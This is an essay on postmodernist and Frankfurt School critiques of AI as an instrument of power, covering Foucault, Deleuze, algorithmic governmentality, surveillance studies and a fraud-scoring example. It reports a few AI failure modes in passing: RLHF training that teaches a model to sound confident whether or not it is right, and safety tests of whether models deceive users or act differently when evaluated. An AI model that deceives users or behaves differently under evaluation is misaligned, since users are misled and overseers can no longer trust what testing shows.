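# Postmodernist and Critical-Theory Critiques of Artificial Intelligence as an Instrument of Power

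## What these critiques are and what they are compared with

Postmodernist and critical-theory critiques of artificial intelligence (AI) treat it as an instrument of power that some people use to govern others and settle what counts as knowledge. They draw on the French thinkers Michel Foucault, Gilles Deleuze, Jean-François Lyotard and Jean Baudrillard, and on the German philosophers of the Frankfurt School. Most of those thinkers died before the first large language model existed, so later readers applied their ideas to AI. Researchers in technical AI safety study many of the same systems and use some of the same words ("control", "values", "power"), but they ask different questions.

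Suppose a company tells its chatbot to answer every question about medication doses by recommending a doctor. A safety researcher wants to know whether the chatbot still does so when a user rephrases the question, claims to be a nurse, or keeps the conversation going for a hundred messages. The researcher would call the chatbot aligned if it pursues the aims and keeps to the values that its developers or users intend. A scholar working in Foucault's manner starts from the company's intention and asks how it affects everyone else. The rule reflects an idea of what an ordinary patient can handle. Millions of users, some with no doctor within reach, learn from it which questions are proper to ask, and they had no say in writing it. Perfect alignment would not resolve this complaint and would probably strengthen it, because a chatbot that never departs from the company's intention carries that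 intention to more people.

### Frankfurt, Paris and after

Critical theory is social theory that studies domination in order to end it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023) applies the narrow sense of the term to several generations of philosophers and social theorists, Marxist in origin, around the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt. A broader sense also includes feminist, postcolonial and critical race theory. Some people also use "critical theory", or just "Theory", for the work of Foucault and his contemporary Jacques Derrida.

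Max Horkheimer, who became the Institute's director around 1930, set out the Frankfurt programme in a 1937 essay, "Traditional and Critical Theory". He argued that traditional theorists take the existing social order as given and look for its regularities, as a physicist would. They believe they are disinterested, but their categories come from that order and help maintain it. Critical theorists ask where categories come from, including their own, with the aim of "emancipation from slavery", by which Horkheimer meant an end to every form of domination.

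The Frankfurt philosophers took from the sociologist Max Weber the worry that instrumental reason, which calculates the best means to an end without examining the end, was crowding out every other kind of reasoning. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which they circulated in 1944 and published in 1947, Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno argued that reason was supposed to free people but had become the main tool for dominating them. They wrote that thought turns into an automatic process that imitates the machine, "so that it can finally be replaced by the machine". They were describing how bureaucracy and capitalist production affect people's habits of mind, with fascist Germany and the United States as their cases, and were not predicting AI. But a more modest version of their argument applies to AI, since an engineer can keep getting better at hitting a target while nobody asks whether the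 target is worth having.

The Paris thinkers had different starting points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Postmodernism* says the term "postmodern" entered philosophy in 1979, when Lyotard published *The Postmodern Condition* and defined the word as "incredulity toward meta-narratives". A metanarrative is a grand story, such as the emancipation of humanity, that people use to justify knowledge and institutions. Horkheimer's programme rests on such a story, so it is awkward to group the Germans and the French together. Lyotard thought that when people stop believing these stories, they judge knowledge by its efficiency instead, a rule he called performativity. Baudrillard wrote about the simulacrum, a sign that no longer depends on an original, and Deleuze about a "control society" that governs by continuously adjusting access and incentives. Scholars also call this group poststructuralists,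 because its members worked with concepts from structuralism, a movement in 1950s and 1960s Paris that explained meaning by the relations among signs.

Postmodernism is a loose label for thought, mostly French and from the 1960s to the 1990s, that distrusts universal accounts of truth, progress and the self. Many of the thinkers given the label rejected it. Derrida and Deleuze did not use the word, and Baudrillard said, "I have nothing to do with postmodernism". When Gérard Raulet raised the subject in a 1983 interview, collected in *Politics, Philosophy, Culture*, Foucault replied, "What are we calling post-modernity? I'm not up to date." He added that he could not see what problem the supposed postmoderns shared. The historian Philipp Sarasin told the journal CJLPA that Foucault had not thought about postmodernity, though one can argue that he contributed to it. It was often opponents who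 grouped these thinkers together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean François Lyotard*, critics applied the word to thinkers who often disagreed with one another, and accused them all of believing that there are no facts.

The accusation fits Foucault badly. When Raulet described postmodernity as a breaking apart of reason, Foucault answered that he saw no such thing. He said that no single form of rationality is reason itself, so one form can replace another without reason collapsing. His books on prisons and hospitals also depend on archives, dates and regulations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he dismissed facts.

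Later feminist and postcolonial theorists used the Frankfurt School's own method to criticise it. Nancy Fraser argued in 1985 that a critical theory ought to take its research questions from the opposition movements of its time, and that the Frankfurt philosophers had failed to theorise the feminist movement, one of the most important. Postcolonial critics point out that some histories of how societies became "modern" omit the colonial rule that helped make them so. Both groups tend to be suspicious of the word "humanity" when a powerful institution uses it, as AI companies often do.

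#### Whether reason can criticise itself

These thinkers disagree most deeply about what justifies a critic's judgments. If reason has become entirely an instrument of domination, then so has the argument of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure of the Frankfurt School's second generation, made this objection to his own teachers. He argued that they needed to leave "at least one rational criterion intact" to explain how all the others had been corrupted. He thought he had found such a criterion in ordinary conversation, because people who argue with one another already presuppose that the better argument should win, whatever they do in practice. Habermas concluded that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion. On his view, a critic can use the ideal of such a discussion to show where a real one falls short.

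Habermas brought a similar charge, which he called performative contradiction, against Foucault, Derrida and others. He argued that they rely on what they reject, because they give reasons and cite evidence while attacking the authority of reason. Writers in Foucault's tradition reply that it is a mistake to look for foundations, because those who do so underestimate how far power has already shaped the norms that seem most neutral and overestimate how much an appeal to reason alone will change. Foucault's position seems less vulnerable than the charge implies, because he criticised particular forms of rationality and said explicitly that having a history does not make them irrational. But this answers only half of Habermas's complaint. A critic who has shown that an arrangement could be different still has to say why another would be better, and Foucault's opponents argue that he had no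 grounds for resisting anything.

The dispute would matter in practice if, for example, an AI company invited a thousand members of the public to deliberate over its chatbot's rules. A follower of Habermas would ask whether everyone affected took part on equal terms, and could in principle be satisfied. A follower of Foucault would study the deliberation as another exercise of power, looking at who wrote the briefing papers and which contributions the moderators treated as reasonable. It is hard to say what reform would satisfy this second critic, or whether the critic is seeking one.

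Yet Foucault thought the two traditions were close. In another part of the Raulet interview, circulated as *Foucault and the Frankfurt School*, he recalled that none of his professors had ever mentioned the School, and said he would have avoided "a number of stupid things" had he known of it. He meant that both traditions studied the history of rationality and approached it in similar ways. He did not say that he accepted Habermas's answer, though people sometimes cite the remark as if it merged the two schools. *Critical Theory*, a survey article, also observes that disagreements within the Frankfurt tradition are sometimes deeper than its disagreements with Foucault.

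### Foucault's account of power

Foucault (1926–1984) matters more to the critique of AI than any other figure here, and he uses the word "power" in an unusual way. Oksala (2003), in *Michel Foucault*, describes him as a historian and philosopher who campaigned for prisoners and rejected the role of the "universal intellectual", the thinker who judges society by universal moral principles. He drew his claims about power mostly from histories of particular institutions.

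Foucault defined power as a relation between people in which one person's actions affect another's conduct, not something anyone possesses. He illustrated this to an interviewer with the tape recorder on the table. If he picked it up and threw it on the ground, that would show only a physical capacity. If he threw it to intimidate the interviewer, or to stop the interviewer from repeating his words, he would be exercising power, because he would be shaping another person's behaviour. Foucault told Raulet that he did not believe in "Power" with a capital P, ruling society from one place; he saw many power relations, in families and offices as well as between classes. By this definition, a computer's ability to sort a million job applications is a capacity, and power is involved once applicants start writing their CVs to suit the employer's software.

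The example also shows why Foucault objected to thinking of power as prohibition. In *Discipline and Punish* (Foucault, 1977), he told historians to stop describing power only by what it excludes, represses or censors: "power produces; it produces reality". His chapter on "docile bodies" uses the example of soldiers. In the early seventeenth century, officers looked for men who already had a soldier's bearing, but by the late eighteenth the army made soldiers out of whoever turned up. A French ordinance of 1764 had recruits stand with heels, thighs, waist and shoulders against a wall until an upright posture became habit. Such drill gives the recruit new abilities and also makes him readier to obey, so a description of only what the army forbids would miss most of what it does to him.

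#### Sovereign, disciplinary and governmental power

In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality*, Foucault described sovereign power, symbolised by the sword, as a right to seize people's goods, labour and blood, and ultimately to kill them. The king could "take life or let live", but he had no comparable means of making anyone live well.

Disciplinary power works by observing people, comparing them with a norm and correcting them until they correct themselves. Its central technique is the examination. The Brothers of the Christian Schools, a French teaching order, wanted their pupils examined every day of the week, in spelling, arithmetic, catechism and handwriting. Each result went into a file, and the files could be used to calculate averages and measure how far each child differed from the rest. The examination also reversed who was visible. Kings had displayed themselves while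 their subjects went unseen, but in an examination the pupil or patient must be visible while the teacher or doctor stays in the background. Foucault illustrated this change with a medal commemorating Louis XIV's first military review, in 1666, which shows a splendid king opposite ranks of identical soldiers under inspection.

Governmental power, or governmentality, works on the conditions under which people conduct themselves. Foucault developed the idea in lectures in the late 1970s. A ministry that wants fewer road deaths can execute reckless drivers or train each driver, but it can also narrow the streets and let insurers raise premiums, so that most people slow down of their own accord. This third approach governs a population, with its rates of accident, illness and birth. Foucault thought that governing populations also involved governing individuals. In *Omnes et Singulatim*, his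 Tanner Lectures, he pointed out that historians had long studied the centralised state, and proposed to study "individualising power" as well. One version is pastoral power, which governs through care and confession, as a pastor looks after each soul.

Modern institutions usually mix these forms, though they are easy to mistake for three periods of history. Foucault wrote that seizure had become one element among others. A delivery company can close a courier's account, which is seizure. It can also use methods that look less like power in the everyday sense. It can show couriers a score that compares them with the average, which many will work to raise without being ordered to, or offer a bonus for rainy evenings and let them choose whether to work.

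#### Power/knowledge and genealogy

The files in the school and the hospital are central to power/knowledge, Foucault's thesis that power produces the fields of knowledge it relies on and that knowledge in turn has effects of power. Jensen and Richardson quote his blunt statement that "power and knowledge directly imply one another".

Foucault describes the mechanism in his account of the hospital. In the seventeenth century, a physician came from outside and made quick, irregular visits. Regulations later set the hours and length of visits, and in 1771 one hospital appointed a resident physician. Regular rounds put patients under almost continuous observation, and doctors could compare patients' records to develop a science of disease. That science strengthened the doctors' position against the religious staff who had run the wards, and gave doctors grounds for observing patients more. Foucault's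 point is that the wards allowed doctors to learn certain things about patients under their authority, which does not imply that what they learned was false.

A few centuries of mostly French institutions cannot establish a general law that power and knowledge "directly imply one another." Foucault told Raulet that no such law fixes the relation between forms of rationality and procedures of domination. It is safer to use the thesis as a reason to ask, about any body of knowledge about people, whose authority made it possible to collect and what they can now do with it.

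Genealogy is the historical method used to pursue the question. Foucault took it from Friedrich Nietzsche, who had traced moral ideas back to unflattering beginnings. A genealogist takes something that seems natural or necessary and looks for the accidents that produced it. Foucault's first large example was the asylum. Medieval Europe had built houses to confine lepers, and the houses remained after the lepers were gone. Seventeenth-century authorities therefore had an existing institution in which to confine the mad, and the modern idea of madness as a disease took shape inside it. Foucault drew the practical lesson that "since these things have been made, they can be unmade", provided that people know how they were made.

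A genealogy can refute the claim that an arrangement had to be as it is, but it cannot show that the arrangement is bad, because many good practices have disreputable origins. Critics of AI who trace a technique back to the barracks or the colonial census sometimes write as though its origins were enough to condemn it. They also need an argument about what the technique does now.

### Language models, safety and ethics

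Many of the arguments about AI and power now concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models are neural networks, mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous amount of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. This reduces the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. After trillions of repetitions, the network has learned grammar, facts and styles of argument that nobody programmed in. It is not yet an assistant, and may continue a question with more questions, as an exam paper would.

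To turn it into an assistant, developers usually train it on sample conversations and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Human raters look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. From many such choices the developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*. In the standard version they fit the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

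1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead means A should win about 88 per cent of the time. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The procedure measures what raters prefer. If they like a confident tone, the model learns to sound confident whether or not it is right. If they disagree with one another, a single score blends their views and hides the disagreement. Developers now combine RLHF with other methods, including feedback from AI models that apply written principles and training on tasks whose results a program can check.

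This training produces very capable systems. At the end of 2026, the strongest work as agents, alone or in large teams. They take a goal, use software tools and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code and do a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies. More than a billion people use AI. The methods for aligning and monitoring these systems are still imperfect. A critique based on the claim that language models do not really work is much harder to defend than it was a few years ago.

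AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems. It mainly addresses misuse, misaligned behaviour and loss of control, in which a system acts against people's intentions and they cannot stop it. Some safety researchers concentrate on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Much of the work consists of testing models, for example to see whether they deceive users or behave differently when they detect that someone is evaluating them.

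AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability and present social harms. An ethics researcher might measure whether a face-recognition system makes more mistakes with dark-skinned women, or ask who is responsible when a welfare agency's software wrongly cuts off a family's benefits. The two fields overlap. For example, a lending model that gives rejected applicants a false reason is a problem for both.

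The critiques that draw on Foucault and the Frankfurt School use many of the same examples as the ethicists, but can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, a tool that scores prisoners for parole may make more errors about black prisoners than white ones. An ethics researcher may try to equalise the error rates. A Foucauldian will ask how prisoners became the kind of people whom officials score, and may worry that a fairer score will make the scoring harder to refuse.

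## Watching people and predicting them

Before a parole board can score a prisoner, guards and clerks have to watch him, compare him with other prisoners and write down what they see. Foucault treated this routine work as itself a way of governing. Later writers argue that computers now let institutions adjust their treatment of a person from moment to moment, and act on a forecast before the person has done anything.

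### The panopticon

The panopticon is a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. Its cells form a ring around a tower. Each cell has one window facing outwards and another facing the tower, so anyone in the tower sees the prisoner outlined against the daylight. Blinds and zig-zag doorways hide the inspector, and side walls stop the prisoners from communicating. In the "Panopticism" chapter of *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault described Bentham's principle as power that is "visible and unverifiable", because the prisoner can always see the tower but can't tell whether anyone there is looking at him.

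Suppose Bentham's prison has 200 cells and an inspector can watch five at a time. If the prisoners could see which way he was facing, 195 of them would know they were unwatched and could do as they liked. Because they can't see him, all 200 have to allow for the chance that he is watching, so one inspector has the effect of forty. The inspector doesn't need to be skilled. Bentham thought the director's family, friends or servants could take a turn in the tower, and Foucault added that their motives would make no difference.

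People become careful when they don't know whether they are being watched, but an institution also needs a norm to show them how to behave. Staff at the École Militaire in Paris sorted pupils into classes by conduct and marked each class on the uniform, with silver epaulettes for the "very good", brown wool for the "bad" and, for a time, sackcloth for a "shameful" class below them. Pupils moved up or down as the reports on them changed. Foucault contrasted this kind of norm with a law, which divides acts into permitted and forbidden and which people can forget about as long as they obey it. Because a norm places everyone on a scale, a pupil who breaks no rule can still fall short.

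Someone also has to keep a record. Foucault's model is a seventeenth-century town under quarantine for plague. Every day an official called the residents of his street by name to their windows and asked about anyone who failed to appear. He reported to the magistrates, and a register listed each resident's name, age and sex. Officials with such a record can compare a person's conduct from month to month and make decisions about people they have never met. Residents who know what goes into the register can correct their own conduct before officials intervene.

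These elements can occur separately. A hidden camera records people who don't know to correct their behavior, and a dummy camera makes people correct theirs without recording anything. Foucault thought that modern institutions combined the two, and that a person under such supervision eventually takes over the inspector's job and "becomes the principle of his own subjection". But he based this argument on designs and regulations. Bentham never persuaded the British government to build his prison, and a plan cannot show how the prisoners would have behaved.

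Online exam proctoring is a close modern equivalent. A student sits an exam at home while a proctor, a program or both watch through the webcam. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) compares this with the panopticon because students cannot tell whether anyone is watching and cannot look back. Proctoring can also impose a norm. If a program flags every glance away from the screen, its designers have assumed a normal way of sitting an exam, and a student with a tic may depart from it without cheating. The same paper notes that researchers have not settled whether proctoring prevents cheating any better than a placebo would. A placebo effect would fit Foucault's account, in which even an empty tower controls prisoners who believe they may be watched. But if the belief alone deters cheating, universities have less reason to record students' bedrooms.

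Bentham's design saves on scarce human attention, but a language model can read every message in a company's chat system, so an employer who installs one doesn't need to bluff. Employees know that software is reading their messages but not what it treats as a bad sign, which might be a slow reply, a joke about a manager or the word "union". They may become more cautious than Bentham's prisoners, who knew the rules. Their employer can also search old messages later for things that nobody was looking for when the employees wrote them.

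### Whether people internalise the gaze

Foucault's account is about people like the driver who keeps to the speed limit on an empty road because she has come to think of speeding as something she does not do. But much of the evidence that people cite for it would fit equally well with a driver who is only calculating and slows down just for speed cameras.

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which everyone acts by calculation and nobody internalises anything. Each person has a desired level of dissent and a degree of boldness, while the authority has a level of tolerance, a capacity for surveillance and a severity of punishment. People either speak out or censor themselves to avoid the penalty. Under perfect surveillance, only their boldness determines which they do, however much dissent they want to express. The model predicts more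 self-censorship in Russia than in China, other things being equal, because Russia's newer system allows deeper surveillance.

A "chilling effect" occurs when people avoid lawful behaviour for fear of the consequences. Frederick Schauer, who wrote the leading theoretical account in 1978, thought its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable", according to the Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of online surveillance by the US National Security Agency in June 2013, researchers could compare what people did before and after the revelations.

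The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) chose 48 English-language Wikipedia articles matching terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb", that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and counted the articles' monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. The average fell from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million after the revelations, a drop of roughly 19 per cent. That could reflect a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic, so he also fitted a regression that separates a sudden change in level from a change in trend. He found that views had been rising before the revelations, dropped immediately by nearly a quarter, and then continued to fall.

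The immediate drop is better supported than the change in trend. Penney found the change in trend only after excluding outlying data for the Hamas article, whose readership had soared during two wars in Gaza. With those data included, the immediate drop was even larger, but the trend did not change. He compared the results with other groups of articles but had no true control group, because online surveillance could affect everyone. Google searches also fell, but by less. The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds* reports that earlier researchers had found a 5 per cent fall in searches for sensitive terms.

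Experiments are better at establishing cause. Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026), in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, recruited 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland and contacted them 19 times over six weeks. Each time, they randomly determined whether a participant would read an account of companies or governments collecting people's data. Participants then rated their comfort with searching for information, sharing opinions and disclosing personal details online. People felt less comfortable than usual after reading an account. But those who had read more accounts in total were not reliably less comfortable than those who had read fewer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people internalize surveillance through repeated exposure. The study also measured comfort rather than behavior, and someone who feels uneasy about a search may still make it.

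For *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (2026), the political scientist David Karpa surveyed 5,025 people in November 2023 in Kazakhstan, where the state has a record of mass surveillance and of punishing critics. He reminded some that the government might be able to see their online activity, assured others that encryption protected their answers, and gave a control group neither message. The reminder reduced answers to sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points overall, by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media, and by 0.9 points among the rest. Karpa's explanation is that better-informed people know which subjects are dangerous. This seems to describe people calculating risk more than surveillance changing their sense of self.

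Experiments of this kind are limited, though, because a reminder of surveillance would not change the answers of someone who had fully internalised it and was already guarded. It would also not change the answers of someone who had never thought about surveillance. The more revealing test is to remove the surveillance and see whether people relax. Karpa's promise of encryption comes close to this, and it had no detectable effect. The respondents' caution may have become a habit, or they may not have believed him.

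Several other researchers have found little or no self-censorship. One study cited by Festic and colleagues compared more than seven million comments on German Facebook pages from before and after a law against online hate speech took effect. Commenters did not write less or change their tone, though the share of deleted comments rose slightly. In a survey of 504 people in Hong Kong, opponents of the government were more afraid of the new national security law, and their fear led them to guard their privacy more carefully and engage more in politics. People also switch tools, as when traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that does not track its users, rose sharply after Snowden's revelations.

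Surveillance may do more damage to groups than to individual opinions. Computer Weekly describes a United Nations study of activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 states who had been targets of digital surveillance. Its author, Romero, concluded that surveillance weakens people's ability to organise and to sustain movements. The participants were not a cross-section of the public, so the study cannot show how common this effect is. The side walls in Bentham's panopticon had the same purpose. Foucault noted that they would prevent plots among convicts and coalitions among workers.

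#### Monitoring at work

By 2025 most firms in several rich countries were using software to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff, a practice known as algorithmic management. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), an OECD survey of managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries, found at least one such tool in 90 per cent of American firms, about 79 per cent of firms in the four European countries and 40 per cent of Japanese firms. Most managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but more than a quarter worried about unclear accountability. Because the respondents were managers, the survey is a poor guide to how the tools affect the workers under them.

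The evidence on whether monitoring changes how people work is mixed. Reason, an American magazine, cites a 2013 study in which weekly revenue rose after restaurants installed software that alerted managers to theft by staff. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2022) combined results from 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance overall, and some evidence that it increases stress. The two findings are compatible, because theft is a definite act that a waiter can stop, whereas performance in most jobs is harder to define and easier to fake. In 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over simulated keyboard activity, which is not the self-discipline that Foucault describes monitoring as producing.

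The panopticon therefore describes the hopes of people who install surveillance better than it describes the results. Reminders of surveillance make some people hold back, usually modestly, but more when they have reason to fear punishment. Others evade the surveillance or do not notice it. The argument that surveillance has a lasting effect on how people see themselves remains mostly theoretical.

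### Deleuze's society of control

Some institutions have less need for people to internalise anything, because they can change what a person is able to do. Deleuze argued this in "Postscript on the Societies of Control", a short essay published in the magazine *L'Autre Journal* in May 1990. He accepted Foucault's account of discipline but thought the age of discipline was over. The family, school, barracks, factory and prison had each enclosed people and formed them according to its own rules. Deleuze compared these enclosures to moulds. He called control a "modulation", like a mould that keeps changing shape while the material is still inside it.

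His clearest example is pay. A factory owner set wages for a whole body of workers, which made them easier to supervise but also easier for a union to mobilise. A corporation adjusts each salary separately and makes employees compete through contests and bonuses. Education has changed in a similar way. A pupil once finished school and started again somewhere else, but in a control society people are never quite finished, because "perpetual training tends to replace the school, and continuous control to replace the examination".

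Deleuze wrote that disciplinary institutions identified a person by a signature and by a number showing their place in a mass of people. In a society of control, a code that grants or refuses access matters instead, and individuals have become "dividuals". He meant that an institution can deal with a person as separate pieces of data without ever combining them. A bank needs only a payment history, an insurer a risk class, and a video site a record of what kept someone watching.

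Deleuze borrowed an example from his collaborator Félix Guattari, who imagined a city where residents use an electronic card to leave their flat, street or neighbourhood. The card does not work on some days or between certain hours. Deleuze thought the computer tracking each person's position mattered more than the barrier. Unlike Bentham's prison, where prisoners have to guess what the inspector wants, this system can stop people whatever they think.

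Shackell, an information systems researcher, applies Deleuze's essay to smartphones. He argues that tracking now matters less than how a phone selects what its owner sees and makes suggestions, both of which it updates each time the owner unlocks it. He is right that the essay fits present-day technology remarkably well, given that it predates the smartphone. It is less reliable as history. Deleuze wrote of prisons and schools, among others, that "everyone knows that these institutions are finished", yet the United States holds more prisoners now than it did in 1990, and most children still go to school.

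The break with discipline was also less sharp than Deleuze suggested. The eighteenth-century Brothers of the Christian Schools ran a points system in which a pupil could use a ten-point privilege to cancel a six-point punishment and get four points back. This system was already continuous, numerical and adjustable. Electronic monitoring of offenders, one of Deleuze's own examples of control, still confines people to their homes. It seems more accurate to say that computers have made continuous adjustment easy and that institutions have added it to their older methods.

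### Governing by profile

Deleuze did not explain how a computer would decide when to open the gate. The Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy and the philosopher Thomas Berns gave an account in *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation* (2013). Algorithmic governmentality is their term for governing through profiles drawn from data, without addressing people as subjects who can answer back. They divide it into three stages, which overlap in practice.

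Governments and companies first store huge quantities of data by default, often before anyone has decided what to use them for. Rouvroy and Berns observe that people abandon such data more than they hand them over, because a single purchase or journey seems too trivial to protect. Software then mines the data for correlations and generates hypotheses from the data, whereas a traditional statistician starts with a hypothesis and tests it. Finally, an institution matches individuals to the resulting profiles and acts on what it expects them to do, increasingly by changing their surroundings.

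Suppose a bank stores every card payment. Its software finds that customers who start buying groceries on credit late at night are more likely to miss a repayment within six months, so the bank lowers the credit limit of every customer who fits the pattern. A nurse who has just moved to night shifts then finds she cannot pay for a train ticket. Nobody has accused her of anything or told her what to do, and she has no reason to connect the refusal with her shopping. Rouvroy and Berns describe this process as using "infra-individual data" to build "supra-individual models", bypassing the individual.

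In *The end(s) of critique*, Rouvroy (2013) uses the term data behaviourism for a way of predicting people's preferences and behaviour from data without considering their motives or what they have to say. The name comes from the school of psychology that studied behaviour without reference to the mind. Rouvroy defends the slowness of the law because a court hearing, though inefficient, gives people a time and place to explain themselves and to dispute the rule as well as the facts.

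Rouvroy writes that whether such predictions work "is not really crucial" to her argument. That wording looks evasive, and she makes the point better with an example from a 2014 talk in Rouvroy and Stiegler (2016), *The Digital Regime of Truth*. She imagines life insurers searching online forums for people who are probably victims of domestic violence, and charging them more because they are likelier to die early. The forecasts might be accurate, but that would only make the practice worse. Rouvroy objects that insurance was supposed to share such risks. In other cases, however, accuracy matters a great deal, and a critic who sets it aside gives up some of the best evidence.

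#### A million benefit claims

Consider an invented welfare agency with one million claimants, of whom 1 per cent, or 10,000, are committing fraud. The agency buys software that gives each claimant a risk score. At the threshold the agency chooses, the software flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent claimants and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. It therefore flags 9,000 people who are committing fraud and 49,500 who are not. Of the 58,500 people under suspicion, about 15 per cent are guilty:

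(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15.

The figure is lower than people expect from an error rate that sounds small because there are 99 honest claimants for every dishonest one. The score is still useful. Investigators who picked 58,500 claimants at random would expect to find 585 cases of fraud, and they would have to investigate 900,000 people to find 9,000. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that a state also fails the public when it declines to use a system that would materially improve people's lives. On these numbers, a good score could spare many honest claimants an investigation.

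The agency could also raise the threshold. Suppose that at a higher setting the software flags only 60 per cent of the fraud but wrongly flags just 0.5 per cent of honest claimants.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claimants flagged | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 49,500 | 4,950 |
| Share of those flagged who are fraudulent | 15% | 55% |
| Fraudulent claimants missed | 1,000 | 4,000 |

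The higher setting spares 44,550 honest people and misses another 3,000 frauds. Nobody can calculate from the data alone whether that is a good exchange. If catching one fraudulent claimant has value *B* and wrongly flagging an honest one does harm *C*, then flagging someone whose probability of fraud is *p* makes sense when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. An agency that flags everyone with a probability above 10 per cent is therefore treating catching one fraud as worth wrongly flagging nine honest people. Choosing that ratio is a political decision, even if an engineer made it by accepting a default setting.

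Rouvroy and Berns add to this statistical argument a point about the people on the list. The software has flagged all 58,500, guilty and innocent, because they resemble other people, and nobody has asked any of them for an explanation. A claimant can deny an accusation, but a high score gives her nothing specific to deny, since she did move house twice and change her bank account. This matters less if the agency uses the score only to decide whom to call first, and a caseworker listens to what she says. It matters more if the agency stops her payments, because it is then penalizing her for resembling other people.

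Having a human make the final decision may help less than one would hope. Rouvroy points out that a judge who releases a prisoner against a computer's recommendation takes personal responsibility for any later crime, while a judge who follows the recommendation can blame the computer. The caseworker who clears a flagged claimant takes on much the same responsibility as the judge who releases the prisoner.

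Rouvroy and Berns go too far, however, when they write that false positives in fraud prevention "will never be interpreted as 'misfires'" because the aim is to miss no true case. If the agency has to spend ten hours investigating every flag, the 49,500 false ones will take 495,000 hours, and its managers will notice. They have much less reason to care when the claimants have to sort out the mistake. Conversational AI also complicates the argument, because an agency could now have a chatbot ask every flagged claimant for an explanation. That would meet the complaint that nobody asks, but it would help claimants only if their answers could change the decision.

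#### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen when an agency makes claimants responsible for correcting errors. The government wanted to recover overpaid welfare benefits, so its computers compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and a person supplied no further evidence, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

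A hypothetical student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims benefits. The system divides her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, which gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported earning nothing. She now appears to owe money, and to clear herself she has to find payslips that may be several years old.

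In 2021 a Federal Court judge approved a class-action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, described the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The calculation at the centre of Robodebt was a division by 26, though people often cite the scheme as an AI scandal. Its software did not learn from data or predict anyone's behaviour. Ministers and officials chose the method and kept using it after government lawyers warned that it did not fit the law. The case is better evidence about automation and administrative power than about machine learning. An accurate model would not have fixed the scheme, because the government would still have been demanding that people disprove debts it had no legal basis to claim.

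Robodebt also fits the theory imperfectly. Rouvroy writes that algorithmic government never calls on people to account for themselves, but Robodebt consisted largely of such demands. Its victims had to explain themselves at length to a system that accepted only documents many of them no longer had. Rouvroy and Berns argue that the new methods no longer rely on the average, but Robodebt worked by averaging. It also had a norm, since it treated a steady wage as the usual case and irregular work as a discrepancy. The case does support Rouvroy on one point, because the slow and inefficient procedures of the courts finally forced the government to stop.

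### Whether algorithms govern "without norms"

Rouvroy and Berns describe the new statistics as having an "a-normative objectivity", meaning that they work without an ideal person in view. The officials at the École Militaire held up one model of a good pupil, whereas a data-mining system relates each case to a shifting set of other cases. The norms then *seem* to come from reality itself, and people find them hard to challenge. Rouvroy and Berns say explicitly that even autonomous machines carry their designers' intentions and views of the world, although some readers take the phrase to mean that nobody's values are involved.

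The narrower claim comes closest to being true for software that groups similar cases without instructions about what the groups should mean, though an analyst still decides which facts to include and what counts as similar. Most scores an agency would buy depend on labels. Developers collect past cases, label each as fraudulent or honest, and adjust the model until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. If investigators spent the previous decade looking mainly at single mothers, the files will contain many single mothers who committed fraud and few businessmen who did, and the model will learn that pattern along with any real differences between the groups.

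The choice of what the model should look for is even more clearly a norm. The agency could use the same million files to train a model to find people who are entitled to benefits they have never claimed. The data and the mathematics would hardly change, but the people on the list would receive a letter offering them money. Choosing to look for fraud rather than underpayment is a decision about the agency's purpose, made before the model finds any correlations.

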